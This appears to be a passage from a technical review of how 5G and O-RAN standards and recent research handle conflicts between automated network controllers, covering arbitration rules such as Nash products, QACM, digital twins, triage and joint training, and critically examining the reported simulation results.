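Before making a change, a loop submits an action plan to the coordinator, which compares it with other loops' plans and the changes they have already made. The coordinator can accept or reject the plan, suggest a different one, narrow the range of values the loop may use, or take away its control of a setting.

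ETSI recommends small steps when the effect of a change is uncertain. To justify a large step, a loop submits its predicted improvement and its confidence in the prediction. A loop that has "consistently made good decisions" can go on a list of trusted loops, and the coordinator then stops checking its plans.

This last rule seems risky for learned controllers from outside vendors, because a software update can make a good record out of date. ETSI does not define how many good decisions are enough or describe how to remove a loop from the list.

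### After a loop acts

During drafting, Nokia proposed that loops share their latest actions and the changes they can tolerate. In the published version, a loop that makes a change can register its tolerance as a percentage, and the coordinator passes this limit to the next loop that is about to act in the same area. That loop must report a conflict if its change exceeds the limit.

The coordinator can then calculate a compromise. Each loop scores the possible values of the disputed setting from 0 (useless) to 100 (essential), and separately reports the setting's importance to it. ETSI suggests the Nash social welfare function as one way to combine the scores, which in its basic form multiplies the loops' scores for each value. The coordinator picks the value with the highest product.

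Suppose an energy-saving loop and a coverage loop disagree about a cell's transmit power and score three levels as follows.

| | Low power | Medium power | High power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-saving loop | 100 | 70 | 10 |
| Coverage loop | 5 | 60 | 100 |
| Product | 500 | 4,200 | 1,000 |

The compromise is medium power, but the loops supply their own scores. If the energy-saving loop gave medium power 5 and high power 0, the products for low, medium and high power would be 500, 300 and 0, and low power would win. ETSI argues that a common scale shows the coordinator how important each value is to each loop. That is true only if vendors use the scale the same way, and competing vendors have a reason not to. ETSI also says that the compromise should reflect how much each loop needs the setting, but gives no formula for this.

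When a loop does not know which other loops its change will affect, the coordinator asks the others to rate the result from 0 to 10. ETSI prefers ratings to raw KPIs because the loop that made the change may not interpret another loop's KPIs correctly. The coordinator can combine the ratings into a weighted average and may recommend undoing the change. But an average can hide serious harm. If four loops rate a change 9 and a fifth rates it 0, the unweighted average is 7.2, even though a 0 is supposed to mean that no loop should repeat the action in those circumstances.

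A loop can also hand over a decision when its confidence falls below a threshold that the operator sets, on a scale such as 0 to 10. It sends its proposed change and the constraints it has observed to the coordinator or to another loop, which may have a wider view of the network or a more capable model. The recipient can handle the problem itself, send back an action to carry out, or send guidance for a new attempt. ETSI lets whoever builds the loop decide how to calculate confidence, so a loop whose confidence scores are too high would rarely hand over a decision.

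### Priority and human control

Every loop in the 5G specification has a priority from 1 to 10, with 1 the lowest. ETSI adds a second criterion, which favours the loop furthest from meeting its target. If an operator has promised 200 megabits per second and the network delivers 100, the loop responsible for that target has a shortfall of 50% and goes ahead of one with a shortfall of 10%. The specification does not cover cases where the loop with the smaller shortfall has the higher priority.

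The operator can override a loop in several ways. It can restrict the loop to making recommendations, or set conditions that the network must meet before the loop may act. It can also ask a loop to undo a change and declare particular network equipment or software off limits. The 4G coordinator can protect a setting for a fixed time after a change. ETSI defines no attribute for this, but a 5G coordinator could get a similar effect by rejecting new plans for that setting.

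Most of this is advice. All 23 of the specification's requirements on conflict management use "should", which under ETSI's drafting rules marks a recommendation, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement. A vendor that builds a coordination entity must include certain data fields, such as the list of loops' scopes, but those fields do not determine how well the entity makes decisions.

Parts of the text are also unfinished. According to a note under the rating procedure, the data models for reporting actions and ratings still need to be extended. The list of permitted loop types is marked for further study.

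### O-RAN: one interface at a time

O-RAN's design for the near-real-time RIC includes a conflict mitigation function for xApps. An xApp may ask this function for guidance before sending a command to a base station. As with the 4G coordinator, the request is voluntary, so an operator cannot count on every xApp to make it.

The Alliance has since studied conflicts separately for each interface where they arise. The O-RAN Alliance's *74 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2024* (2024) summarizes the first of these studies, a technical report on conflict mitigation. The report covers only conflicts between xApps over E2, the interface through which the near-real-time RIC controls base stations. It describes several types of conflict, briefly evaluates possible solutions and recommends what to put into binding specifications later.

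In 2025 the O-RAN Alliance addressed conflicts between policies sent over A1, the interface that carries policies from the non-real-time RIC to the near-real-time RIC. Two of these policies can conflict before any xApp acts on them. For example, one might guarantee a slice's throughput in a cell while another reduces that cell's capacity to save energy. The Alliance's *60 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2025* (2025) lists a study with recommendations for detecting and avoiding such conflicts. An operator who catches a conflict at this stage can correct the policies before they affect any phones.

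The same release updated a study of management by intents, in which an operator states the result it wants and the software works out the settings. The new version discusses intents with conflicting requirements and the conflicting actions that result.

The standards bodies addressed rApps last. rApps reach the services of the non-real-time RIC through the R1 interface, and the O-RAN Alliance's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) includes the first technical report on managing conflicts over those services. The report covers detection, arbitration and mitigation, and proposes solutions and recommendations. The Alliance also updated the A1 study to consider how conflicts between policies relate to conflicts over R1 services, and which existing specifications might have to change.

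All three conflict documents are studies, and none of them requires vendors to build anything. The Alliance published its first report on conflicts between rApps well after operators could install rApps and xApps side by side.

### What remains unstandardized

3GPP and ETSI specify much of the information that controllers can send to a coordinator, but the largest gap in their standards is that neither specifies how the coordinator should weigh one controller's gain against another's loss. The omission is partly deliberate, since operators of crowded city networks and sparse rural ones may reasonably want different weightings. But each operator then has to choose an algorithm or accept the vendor's, and a controller that works well with one coordinator may do badly with another.

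The standards also leave open how much harm amounts to a conflict. ETSI lets the operator set the threshold for worsening KPIs but states that it does not specify how to set that threshold accurately. Conflicts are also hard to count consistently. In ETSI's counters, an "implicit" conflict is between two existing loops, and an "explicit" conflict is between an existing loop and a requested one. O-RAN uses "implicit" in a different sense, so an operator that added its count of implicit conflicts to ETSI's would get a meaningless total.

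The standards are also weak on conflicts that cross platforms. An rApp and an xApp can clash over the same base station through different interfaces, but the 2024 report covers only conflicts between xApps. The 2026 update of the A1 study begins to address this by connecting policies with R1 services, but the Alliance's summary does not mention conflicts with an xApp's commands over E2.

There is little standard testing of how rApps handle conflicts. In 2025 the O-RAN Alliance updated its test specification for rApps and the platform that hosts them. The Alliance said the conformance tests covered data management, A1 policies and the way services are registered and offered to other programs. It did not list conflict handling, so an operator has to test for itself whether two vendors' rApps can share a cell.

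## Who should win when controllers disagree?

Researchers have proposed several rules for the choice that 3GPP and ETSI leave open. Under the oldest rule, the operator ranks the controllers in advance. Under newer ones, the arbiter calculates a compromise, lets only some controllers act, or tries each proposal on a simulated copy of the network. Several papers from 2026 first address whether the arbiter should step in at all. The experiments ran in simulators, mostly with only two controllers in conflict.

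### Fixed priority

Under fixed priority, the arbiter accepts the higher-ranked controller's request and rejects the other. This requires the operator's ranking and a way to detect conflicts, but no information about either controller's goals, so the rule is easy to apply to opaque programs from outside vendors.

Choosing the ranking is the hard part. *ACCoRD* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2026) tested both possible rankings of a handover xApp and a load-balancing xApp, as baselines for a learning arbiter. The simulated network had eight 5G base stations, and the xApps controlled the same settings as in the 2023 simulation. An xApp that lost a conflict also had to pause before making new requests. Each lost connection or blocked call added 0.4 to a penalty, and each ping-pong handover added 0.05. The table shows the average penalty over 36 random placements of the phones.

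| Phones | No arbiter | Handover xApp first | Load balancer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 303 | 292 | 330 |
| 76 | 424 | 413 | 449 |
| 100 | 583 | 569 | 603 |

Putting handovers first reduced the penalty by 3 to 4%, while putting load balancing first increased it by 3 to 9%. An operator who picked the wrong ranking would have done better with no arbiter. The paper gives no error margins for these averages, which matters for a gain as small as 3%. The result also depends on the weights. An operator who cared much more about blocked calls than lost connections might prefer the opposite ranking.

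A fixed ranking also blocks harmless requests. If energy saving outranks throughput, the arbiter rejects the throughput controller's requests even when some setting would satisfy both goals.

### Compromise values from game theory

An arbiter can choose a value between the controllers' requests instead of granting one of them. Under the Nash rule, which ETSI suggests, it picks the value that gives the highest product of the controllers' scores. Wadud and colleagues tried this on xApps before they developed QACM and found that controllers often missed their service targets. The rule maximizes the combined score without checking whether each controller meets its own target. A weighted sum of the scores, which they used when one controller mattered more, had the same weakness.

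QACM stands for quality-of-service-aware conflict mitigation. Each xApp has a target for its KPI, such as a minimum throughput or a maximum power consumption. The arbiter asks the xApps involved to predict their KPIs at each candidate value, and then picks the value with the lowest cost:

*cost = 1000 × Σ wᵢdᵢ − (number of targets met)²*

Here *dᵢ* is the amount by which controller *i* would miss its target, on a common scale, and the weights *wᵢ* add up to 1. If a controller meets or exceeds its target, *dᵢ* = 0, so the arbiter gives no extra credit for exceeding it. Suppose a coverage xApp and an energy-saving xApp have equal weights but request different transmit powers. With the invented values below, the arbiter picks 15 dBm (a logarithmic unit of power).

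| Transmit power | Coverage xApp misses by | Energy-saving xApp misses by | Targets met | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dBm | 0.020 | 0 | 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| 15 dBm | 0.003 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 |
| 20 dBm | 0 | 0.010 | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

Wadud and colleagues simulated a similar conflict with two base stations and ten phones. The energy-saving xApp requested 6 dBm, about 4 milliwatts, and the coverage xApp requested 40 dBm, which is 10 watts. With equal weights, QACM set the power to 15 dBm, which met the power target exactly and missed the throughput target by 3%. The Nash rule set it to 6 dBm and missed the throughput target by 39%. When the coverage xApp had a weight of 0.9, QACM raised the power only to 16 dBm, while the weighted sum set it to 40 dBm and exceeded the power target by 256%.

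The comparison is probably unfair to the Nash rule, which multiplies scores. That makes sense only if the scores are positive, but the researchers rescaled each KPI to its distance from the average, so below-average values became negative. At 6 dBm, throughput and power consumption are both low, and their two negative scores multiply to a positive number. That may be why the rule picked an extreme even though it is meant to find compromises. The percentages must refer to the rescaled values too, since the paper reports that power consumption at 6 dBm is 142% below its target, and actual power consumption cannot be negative.

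QACM can also leave a minority permanently dissatisfied. In a mathematical model with five invented xApps, a value that satisfied two of them pushed a third below its target. With equal weights, QACM kept that value because it satisfied two xApps and failed only one. Because QACM favors values that meet more targets, it could encourage a vendor to sell one program as two.

The bigger obstacle is the information QACM requires. Wadud and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the KPIs using data they generated with simple formulas, and they acknowledge that KPIs in a real network also depend on changing conditions. Adamczyk and Kliks call QACM impractical for networks with several vendors because the xApps have to supply non-standard inputs. A vendor could also skew its predictions in its own favour, as it could with the scores in ETSI's scheme.

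If an arbiter without such predictions chooses a value between the two requests, the result can be worse than granting either one. In *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, the simulated network's total throughput dipped when the power was 70 to 80% of the way from the energy-saving request to the coverage request, then partly recovered at full power. The likely cause is interference with neighbouring cells.

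### Letting only some controllers act

An arbiter can also decide which xApps may run, without changing their requests. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh, 2025) argues that this suits conflicts that depend on circumstances, since two xApps may work well together in light traffic but conflict in heavy traffic. Once a second, the paper's scheduler uses the users' average speed and the average traffic to decide which xApps will be active. The scheduler is a neural network that learns by trial and error which choice gives the best value of one network-wide KPI, here the total data rate. It needs no information about the xApps' goals or methods.

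The researchers simulated four radio units and 16 users. One xApp set transmit power and the other assigned groups of PRBs to users. Each had trained alone, with the resource it did not control divided equally. Running them together without a scheduler reduced performance by 5% when users were slow and traffic was light, and by 16% when users were fast and traffic was heavy. For example, the power xApp might allocate power to PRBs that the other xApp had not assigned to any user.

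In one version, the scheduler could activate either xApp or both. When it switched one off, that xApp's last settings stayed in force. This worked better than running both xApps all the time but worse than running a single xApp. The scheduler could have matched the single xApp by keeping only that one active from the start and leaving the other resource equally divided, but it apparently never learned this simple policy in training.

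Cinemre and colleagues then added two basic programs, one that divided power equally and one that divided PRBs equally. The scheduler had to choose one program for each resource. This arrangement produced a higher data rate than all the others, including either learned xApp alone, probably because a learned xApp could now work under the conditions in which it had trained, without settings left over from another xApp.

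Scheduling avoids retraining the xApps, but an operator would probably have to retrain the scheduler whenever it installed a new xApp. The method also suits these two xApps unusually well because both are meant to raise the data rate. Switching one off does less harm than switching off load balancing or handover optimization, because no other controller would do the inactive one's job.

### Trying each proposal on a digital twin

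In COMIX, the arbiter applies each proposed action to a digital twin and carries out the one with the best score. The operator decides what the score measures. Giannopoulos and colleagues tried five versions:

- the highest total throughput
- the lowest total power
- the most throughput per watt
- the fewest users with less than 2 megabits per second
- the fewest users with less than 2 megabits per second per watt

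The last two versions break ties in favor of lower power. The xApps can remain opaque because the arbiter needs only their proposed actions and an accurate digital twin.

The test had three radio units, 12 users and two xApps trained by reinforcement learning to set power, one for throughput and the other for energy efficiency. The baseline had no arbiter, so the last request to arrive took effect. All five versions of COMIX used less power than the baseline, but only the version that maximized throughput had higher throughput.

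COMIX picked the energy-efficiency xApp's action in the vast majority of decisions. A fixed priority for that xApp might therefore have saved much of the same power without a twin, but the researchers did not test one. COMIX also cannot choose a value between the two proposals, even when one would be better. Cinemre and colleagues add that testing every proposal takes time, and an arbiter for xApps has little of it.

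The twin in this experiment was the same software in which both xApps had trained, so the results cannot show what happens when a twin is wrong. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, from July 2026, takes up that problem. Its arbiter considers 21 evenly spaced values between an energy-saving xApp's request for 10 dBm and a coverage xApp's request for 46 dBm. For each value, the twin predicts

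*utility = total throughput − energy weight × transmit power in watts*

The arbiter applies the value with the highest predicted utility and compares the prediction with the result on the live network. It keeps a running average of the errors:

*new average = 0.7 × old average + 0.3 × latest error*

The arbiter follows the twin while the twin's average prediction error stays below 1. Otherwise it returns to the value that has produced the highest utility so far on the live network. If every prediction is off by 2, the average passes 1 after two steps. If every prediction is off by 1.2, it takes six steps, and a constant error below 1 never triggers the switch.

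The simulation had seven cells with 42 phones near the cell edges. The researchers made the twin inaccurate by overstating the neighbouring cells' transmit power by up to 10 decibels. With the largest error and an energy weight of 0.1, an arbiter that always followed the twin fell 11.19 short of the best possible utility. The arbiter with the fallback fell only 0.55 short, and its total throughput was about 64 megabits per second instead of 53.

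The paper also compares several rules on the same network. The table shows regret averaged over seven energy weights and six sizes of twin error, where 0 is the best available value and 1 is the worst. The service targets were a minimum throughput and a maximum transmit power of 19 dBm.

| Rule | Average regret | Service targets met |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the twin, with the fallback | 0.017 | 74% |
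| Always grant the energy-saving request | 0.046 | 100% |
| Choose the value that meets the most targets, as in QACM | 0.046 | 100% |
| Always use the midpoint | 0.053 | 50% |
| Always follow the twin, as in COMIX | 0.159 | 72% |
| Always grant the coverage request | 0.665 | 50% |

On average, always granting the energy-saving request was much better than trusting a twin that was often wrong. Following an accurate twin gave the best possible result, so this comparison depends on how often and how badly real twins go wrong. The rules also rank differently depending on the measure. The arbiter with the fallback had the lowest regret, but it met fewer service targets than always prioritising energy saving, because those targets favoured low power.

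The test conditions favored the fallback. Only the twin changed during a run, while the live network's response to each power level stayed the same. Each run also began with ten steps in which the twin was accurate, so the arbiter always had a good value to return to. A real twin often becomes inaccurate because the network has changed, and then the best earlier value may be out of date too. The paper assumes that the best value changes slowly and suggests giving old observations less weight if it does not. The researchers also chose the threshold of 1 from five candidates using the same runs they reported.

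Another weakness is that the arbiter can check the twin only at the value currently in use, so a twin that is accurate at that value but wrong at all the others would pass.

### Should the arbiter intervene at all?

AURA's admission checks reject changes that are infeasible or come too soon. When two admissible requests target the same setting, the arbiter may not need to choose between the controllers. Zolghadr and colleagues argue that most earlier methods treat every shared setting as a conflict. Their compatibility test lets controllers share a setting if the ranges they accept overlap for every KPI they both monitor, and the latest request takes effect. Otherwise, the arbiter uses fixed priority.

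Testing pairs of controllers is enough to show whether all their ranges overlap. Suppose three controllers accept 14 to 26, 20 to 30 and 24 to 36. The highest lower limit is 24 and the lowest upper limit is 26, so the two controllers with those limits both accept 24 to 26. The other controller accepts those values too, because its range starts no higher than 24 and ends no lower than 26. The arbiter can repeat the test for each KPI.

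The single-cell simulation paired a throughput controller with an energy-saving controller, each with a tolerance of 10 megabits per second. It also included targets too far apart to pass the test. The researchers ran each case 100 times in the network simulator ns-3. The last column gives the median drift, where drift is the average violation of the two controllers' ranges.

| Distance between targets (Mbit/s) | Width of the range both accept (Mbit/s) | Drift |
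|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 | 3 or more | Under 0.2% |
| Between 18 and 20 | Less than 2 | Up to about 5.8% |
| 25 | None | About 26% |

In the middle row, the goals are compatible, but the network can't meet both at once. With targets 19 apart, both controllers would accept anything from 27.5 to 28.5 megabits per second, but no available PRB allocation produced a rate in that range. One allocation may give too little for the throughput controller and the next too much for the energy-saving controller, so the two can keep reversing each other's changes. Too little traffic can also make a shared range unreachable. A complete test would need a model of what the network can deliver, which Zolghadr and colleagues plan to add.

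The 26% drift in the last row reflects the priority rule as much as the incompatible goals. With targets 25 apart, the throughput controller accepted at least 30.5 megabits per second and the energy-saving controller at most 25.5. If the energy-saving controller, which had priority, stayed within its own range, a combined drift of 26% means that throughput was roughly 15 megabits per second, about 52% below the throughput controller's minimum. A steady 28 would have given a drift of only about 9% by the same formula. The available allocations could only come close to 28, but a compromise would probably still have done much less harm than priority.

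The compatibility test has a larger gap, which is that it automatically passes controllers with no KPI in common. In the QACM simulation, the coverage xApp had a throughput target and the energy-saving xApp had a power target. They would pass the test, yet neither 15 nor 16 dBm met both targets. Zolghadr and colleagues leave KPIs that depend on each other to future work.

### Tolerate, defer or mitigate

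Even a real conflict may be too mild or too short to justify intervention. In conflict triage, the arbiter can tolerate a conflict, defer the decision and measure again, or mitigate the conflict by changing or blocking a request.

In October 2026, Wadud and colleagues proposed making this choice by weighing the harm of a conflict against the drawbacks of resolving it. The arbiter estimates the harm of doing nothing from factors such as the pair's severity index, the size and duration of the KPI drop, and the share of the network affected. It then estimates how much of that harm each of six remedies would prevent, and subtracts drawbacks such as extra signalling, delay and disruption to other control loops. If the best remedy has a net benefit above 0.18 and the estimate is reasonably certain, the arbiter uses it. If the net benefit is below −0.02, the arbiter tolerates the conflict. Otherwise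 it waits, but after two deferrals it intervenes anyway.

In 30 simulated runs with four xApps, the arbiter deferred 66.8% of conflicts, mitigated 19.8% and tolerated 13.4%. The table compares the arbiter with simpler policies.

| Policy | Interventions per run | Net benefit per intervention | Net benefit per conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always intervene | 118.3 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Cost-aware triage | 23.4 | 0.132 | 0.027 |
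| Intervene whenever the estimated net benefit is positive | 53.0 | 0.103 | 0.047 |

The paper emphasizes that triage achieved 3.9 times as much benefit per intervention as always intervening, but it achieved less in total because it passed up many interventions that were worth a little. Intervening whenever the estimated net benefit was positive produced the largest total. All these benefits are the model's own estimates, and Wadud and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that its loss formula predicts real losses better than alternatives would.

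*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, from November 2026, bases the decision on a measured KPI instead. In its example, a coverage xApp requests more transmit power while an energy-saving xApp requests less. The arbiter predicts the weakest phone's signal by adding the net change in power to the current signal. In earlier runs, 95% of such predictions were within 3.36 decibels of the actual value. The minimum acceptable signal is −95 dBm. The arbiter tolerates the conflict if the predicted signal is at least 3.36 decibels above that minimum, mitigates it if the predicted signal is more than 3.36 decibels below, and otherwise defers for up to a second.

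Suppose the requests are for 1 decibel more and 1 decibel less, so they cancel out.

| Current signal | Predicted range | Decision | What the base station receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| −90 dBm | −93.36 to −86.64 | Tolerate | Both requests |
| −95 dBm | −98.36 to −91.64 | Defer | Only the increase |
| −102 dBm | −105.36 to −98.64 | Mitigate | Only the increase |

The arbiter can also allow part of a cut. If the signal is −92.5 and the deferral time has run out, it allows a cut of 0.14 decibels, which uses up the safety margin.

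The simulation had 13 cells and 117 phones. In one run with 400 conflicts, an arbiter that gave the coverage xApp fixed priority intervened every time. The triage arbiter mitigated 280 conflicts, deferred 101 and tolerated 19, and the average proportions over 20 runs were almost the same. The paper counts only the mitigated conflicts as interventions, so it reports 30% fewer. But as the table shows, a deferral sends the base station the same command as blocking the cut. If deferrals also count as interventions, the total falls by only 4.75%, from 400 to 381.

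Triage also beat fixed priority on performance. Throughput rose from 76.8 to 80.2 megabits per second, energy use fell by 0.7%, and the weakest signal was below the minimum at 58% of decisions instead of 79%. The stronger signal is puzzling because, in any single conflict, the triage arbiter allows no more power than fixed priority would. The difference must come from how the network and the xApps respond over many cycles, which the paper does not trace.

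The error margin is reliable only if future prediction errors resemble past ones. In the simulation, the margin covered 94.7% of new cases, close to the intended 95%, and the arbiter never tolerated a conflict that then pushed the signal below the minimum. But a new xApp or an unusual traffic pattern could produce larger errors than any the arbiter has recorded.

### What the arbiter needs to know

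An operator can see a controller's requests without the vendor's help. The controller's targets, tolerances and predictions are harder to get, and the vendor may prefer not to disclose them.

| Rule | What the arbiter must know about each controller | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | Its rank and the settings it changes | A way to detect conflicts |
| Nash product or weighted sum | Its score for every possible value of the setting | Weights, if some controllers matter more |
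| QACM | Its target and its predicted KPI for every possible value | Weights |
| Scheduling | How to switch it on and off | Traffic and movement data, one network-wide goal, training |
| Choice on a digital twin (COMIX) | Its proposed action | An accurate twin and a way to score results |
| Digital twin with a fallback | Its proposed value | A twin, a way to score results, live measurements |
| Compatibility test | Its target and tolerance for each KPI | A ranking for controllers that fail the test |
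| Cost-aware triage | The severity of its conflict with each other controller | Estimates of the harm and of each remedy's costs and effects |
| Confidence-aware triage | Its proposed change | A limit for the protected KPI, a prediction model and its past errors |

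## Would training the controllers together remove the need for an arbiter?

An arbiter deals with conflicting requests after the controllers make them. Training the controllers together could prevent some of those conflicts. In simulations, jointly trained controllers work better together, but replacing one can push the network outside its service limits.

### What a controller misses when it trains alone

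In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that brought higher rewards. This works best when the same action in the same situation keeps having the same average result, which is no longer the case when a second program is learning on the same network.

Suppose an energy saver and a load balancer are both learning on cells A, B and C. At first the load balancer spreads phones evenly, so the energy saver learns that it can switch A off at 20% load without harm. The load balancer then learns to send most of A's phones to B, because that takes fewer handovers. Switching A off now overloads B, so what the energy saver learned is no longer true. Researchers call this non-stationarity, which *Asynchronous MultiAgent Reinforcement Learning for 5G Routing under Side Constraints* (2026) defines as each agent's environment shifting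 while the others learn.

O-RAN's specifications require vendors to train and validate models offline before deployment, as Cinemre and colleagues note. If the programs then stay fixed, they no longer disturb each other's learning, but they can still meet situations that were absent from their training. For example, a load balancer trained with every cell switched on has not been trained for a neighbouring cell being off. Fang and colleagues trained pairs of xApps in separate environments and then ran them together. Some pairs trapped phones on low-power base stations, and others exceeded a limit on total power that neither xApp exceeded alone.

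A vendor can train its controller under more varied conditions. *AI-Native Open RAN* (2026) recommends digital twins and testbeds with different traffic, layouts and interference, but adds that the benefit depends on how much the conditions differ. Training on varied traffic also doesn't replace training alongside other vendors' controllers.

### Exchanging intentions

*Multi Agent Team Learning in Disaggregated Virtualized Open Radio Access Networks (O-RAN)* (2020) proposed treating O-RAN controllers as a team that shares observations. Zhang, Zhou and Erol-Kantarci (2022), in *Team Learning-Based Resource Allocation for Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN)*, built a version with two xApps. One sets the transmit power for each group of PRBs, and the other assigns the groups to users. Without coordination, the power xApp may boost a group that the other xApp gives to a user with little to download.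 With team learning, each decision has four steps:

1. The power xApp chooses provisional power levels from its own measurements.
2. It sends them to the assignment xApp, which takes them into account when assigning the groups.
3. The assignment xApp sends back its intended assignment.
4. The power xApp chooses the final power levels with a second neural network, which also reads that assignment.

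The simulation had four base stations and 30 users and covered about 33 minutes of network time. When users moved at 20 metres per second and each had light traffic of 4 megabits per second, team learning raised total throughput by 4.6% compared with the same xApps without messages. At 6 megabits per second, the gain was 8.8%, and the network dropped 64.8% fewer packets.

The xApps in the comparison group also learned side by side on one network, so the experiment measures only the benefit of the messages. xApps that vendors had trained separately might have done worse. The task was fairly easy to coordinate because both xApps were rewarded for throughput, so neither had to give anything up for the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* describes later work by He and colleagues in which xApps with different objectives learned jointly and clearly outperformed independently trained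 ones.

Team learning requires a lot from vendors. Even after training, every xApp must send and understand messages about intended actions in a common format. Zhang and colleagues suggest training the models on servers attached to the non-real-time RIC, so vendors would deliver trainable models instead of finished products. Wadud and colleagues objected in 2024 to the data sharing and to the amount of computation, which limits how many xApps can take part. *Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Resource Allocation in O-RAN Slicing* (2022) has each xApp train its own model and submit it to a coordination model, which estimates the value of joint actions. Training can then stay local, but the vendor still has to hand over its model.

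### A new partner

Controllers can also train together without exchanging messages. *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (Ko, Jeong and Hong, 2026) studies an energy-saving rApp that switches cells off and a load-balancing xApp that changes handover offsets. Simple rules for these jobs can produce an endless loop. The load balancer moves phones out of a cell, the energy saver switches off the nearly empty cell, the remaining cell becomes overloaded, and the energy saver has to switch the first one back on. The loop can occur even when a balanced setting would serve everyone.

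The group's earlier method, ACCORD (unrelated to the similarly named ACCoRD), trains the two programs together with separate rewards. The load balancer loses reward for handovers and for poorly served phones, meaning those with no coverage or less than 80% of the data rate they need. The energy saver gains reward for saving energy but loses reward for poor service, with the penalty weighted by λ. Training adjusts λ to keep the average share of poorly served phones within the operator's limit.

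In a simulation with seven cells and 100 phones, Ko and colleagues compared the programs at about the same level of service, close to a 5% limit. The rule-based pair reversed 80% of its switch-offs within six minutes, compared with 32% for the ACCORD pair. The network had a dwell time of five minutes, so the rule-based pair often switched cells back on almost as soon as it could. Joint training prevented many of these quick reversals without an arbiter.

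ACCORD's programs are fixed after training, which causes trouble when the operator replaces one. Ko and colleagues' method, ATTUNE, makes λ an input to the energy saver, so the operator can change it after training. To test how programs work with new partners, the researchers combined energy savers from some training runs with load balancers from others. The table shows how many of 20 such pairs came within half a percentage point of a 5% target for poorly served phones. All pairs ran on a network with 100 phones.

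| Training conditions | Fixed λ: pairs near target | Fixed λ: average share poorly served | Adjusted λ: pairs near target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with 100 phones | 6 | 5.1% | 20 |
| Energy saver with 100, load balancer with 75 | 0 | 7.7% | 18 |
| Energy saver with 75, load balancer with 100 | 0 | 13.5% | 12 |

The programs in the first row used the same method, simulator and traffic load, and differed only in the random element of training. Even so, half the new pairs exceeded the 5% limit when λ was fixed. The original pairs also exceeded their limits in 4 of 15 tests, so the new partner was not the only cause. But products from two real vendors would differ much more than these programs.

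ATTUNE corrects λ once per cycle, a compressed day of traffic:

*new λ = old λ × exp(0.5 × (measured share − target share) / target share)*

If 10% of phones are poorly served and the target is 5%, λ rises by a factor of about 1.65, and the energy saver becomes more cautious. Three of the 20 pairs in the first row still slightly exceeded the limit, but all 20 met it when the researchers lowered the target to 4.8%. Recalibrating the energy saver for each partner, as ACCORD requires, worked somewhat better. It saved 26.0% of the energy with 4.5% of phones poorly served, compared with 25.2% and about 5% for ATTUNE.

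The correction takes time. In a separate test, the network typically needed 18 to 19 cycles to return to its target after a change in load, or nearly three weeks if a cycle stands for a day. ATTUNE also could not cope with much more traffic than it had trained on. With 125 phones, 10.7% were poorly served, compared with 9.2% under a simple rule that stops all switch-offs when traffic is unusually heavy. (Even with every cell on, the network missed the 5% limit.)

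ATTUNE therefore avoids retraining by adding an outside component that measures service across the network and steers one of the programs, the energy saver. This component does part of an arbiter's work, although it does not choose between requests. It works only if the energy saver's vendor has built in an extra input for it.

### Merging several controllers into one

Erdol, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *xApp Distillation*, replace the separate programs with a single one that learns to imitate them. The method has four stages:

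1. Each vendor trains its xApp separately.
2. The operator runs each xApp alone on the network where the merged program will work, and records what the xApp measures and which action it chooses.
3. A new neural network, the student, learns from these recordings to make the same choices as the original xApps, its teachers.
4. The operator installs the student in place of the teachers.

The operator does not need to know how the teachers work internally, and they may be neural networks or fixed rules. In the test, one teacher xApp controlled handovers and PRBs, and the other controlled handovers and transmit power. The student had a separate output for each of the three tasks, and each teacher trained only the outputs for the tasks it controlled.

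Erdol and colleagues compared the student with individually trained xApps and with team-trained xApps. Both groups of xApps ran under a basic arbiter, which applied only one xApp's action in a direct conflict and undid an action if performance then fell. The researchers counted an outage whenever the data rate dropped below a threshold. With the threshold at 10 megabits per second, the student had 83.3% fewer outages than the team-trained xApps. At 50 megabits per second, it had 33.3% fewer than the individually trained ones.

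Part of that advantage may come from removing a poor arbiter, since Erdol and colleagues mention that its delays and reversals caused interruptions. They did not test the separate xApps without an arbiter or with a better one. The paper gives only one reward formula, a data rate weighted for fairness, so the test does not show what a student learns from teachers with opposing goals.

Merging the xApps removes conflicts between separate programs, but the settings the merged model chooses may still conflict. The student learned to assign PRBs from one set of recordings and to set power from another. Neither set showed the two xApps acting together, so the student was not trained to choose PRB assignments and power levels that work well together.

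A merged program is also harder to maintain. If a vendor improves its xApp, the operator has to record it again and retrain the student. When handovers go wrong, the log contains only the student's commands, so the operator can't tell which teacher the mistake came from or switch off only the behaviour learned from that teacher. Adamczyk and Kliks object that merging takes complex work and lacks "plug & play" capability, which is much of the reason for having xApps. Vendors might refuse to let the operator copy their products' behaviour.

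In *Self-coordination of parameter conflicts in D-SON architectures* (2015), Moysen and Giupponi argued that a single learner for all SON functions and cells would become too complex to work in real time. They instead trained the functions separately and used a game-theoretic method to settle conflicts over transmit power.

### An arbiter that learns

The operator can also leave the controllers unchanged and train only the arbiter. *SON coordination for parameter conflict resolution* (2014) did this for load balancing and handover optimization, treating both as black boxes and using reinforcement learning to settle clashes over the handover offset. ACCoRD, by Adamczyk and Kliks, is a recent version for the same pair as xApps. It works as follows:

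1. When the xApps' requests conflict, a neural network receives up to three proposed changes (to the offset, the hysteresis and the time-to-trigger) and 11 measurements of the cell and its users.
2. For each change, it chooses whether to accept it, raise or lower the proposed value by one step, or reject it and make the xApp wait 10 seconds.
3. It then receives a reward based on the change in ping-pongs, lost connections and blocked calls.

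ACCoRD trained for 10,000 seconds of simulated time before the tests. Its penalty, on the same measure used to compare fixed rankings, was 298 with 57 phones, 403 with 76 and 550 with 100, where lower is better. Compared with fixed priority for the handover xApp, ACCoRD did about 2% worse with 57 phones and 2 to 3% better with 76 and 100.

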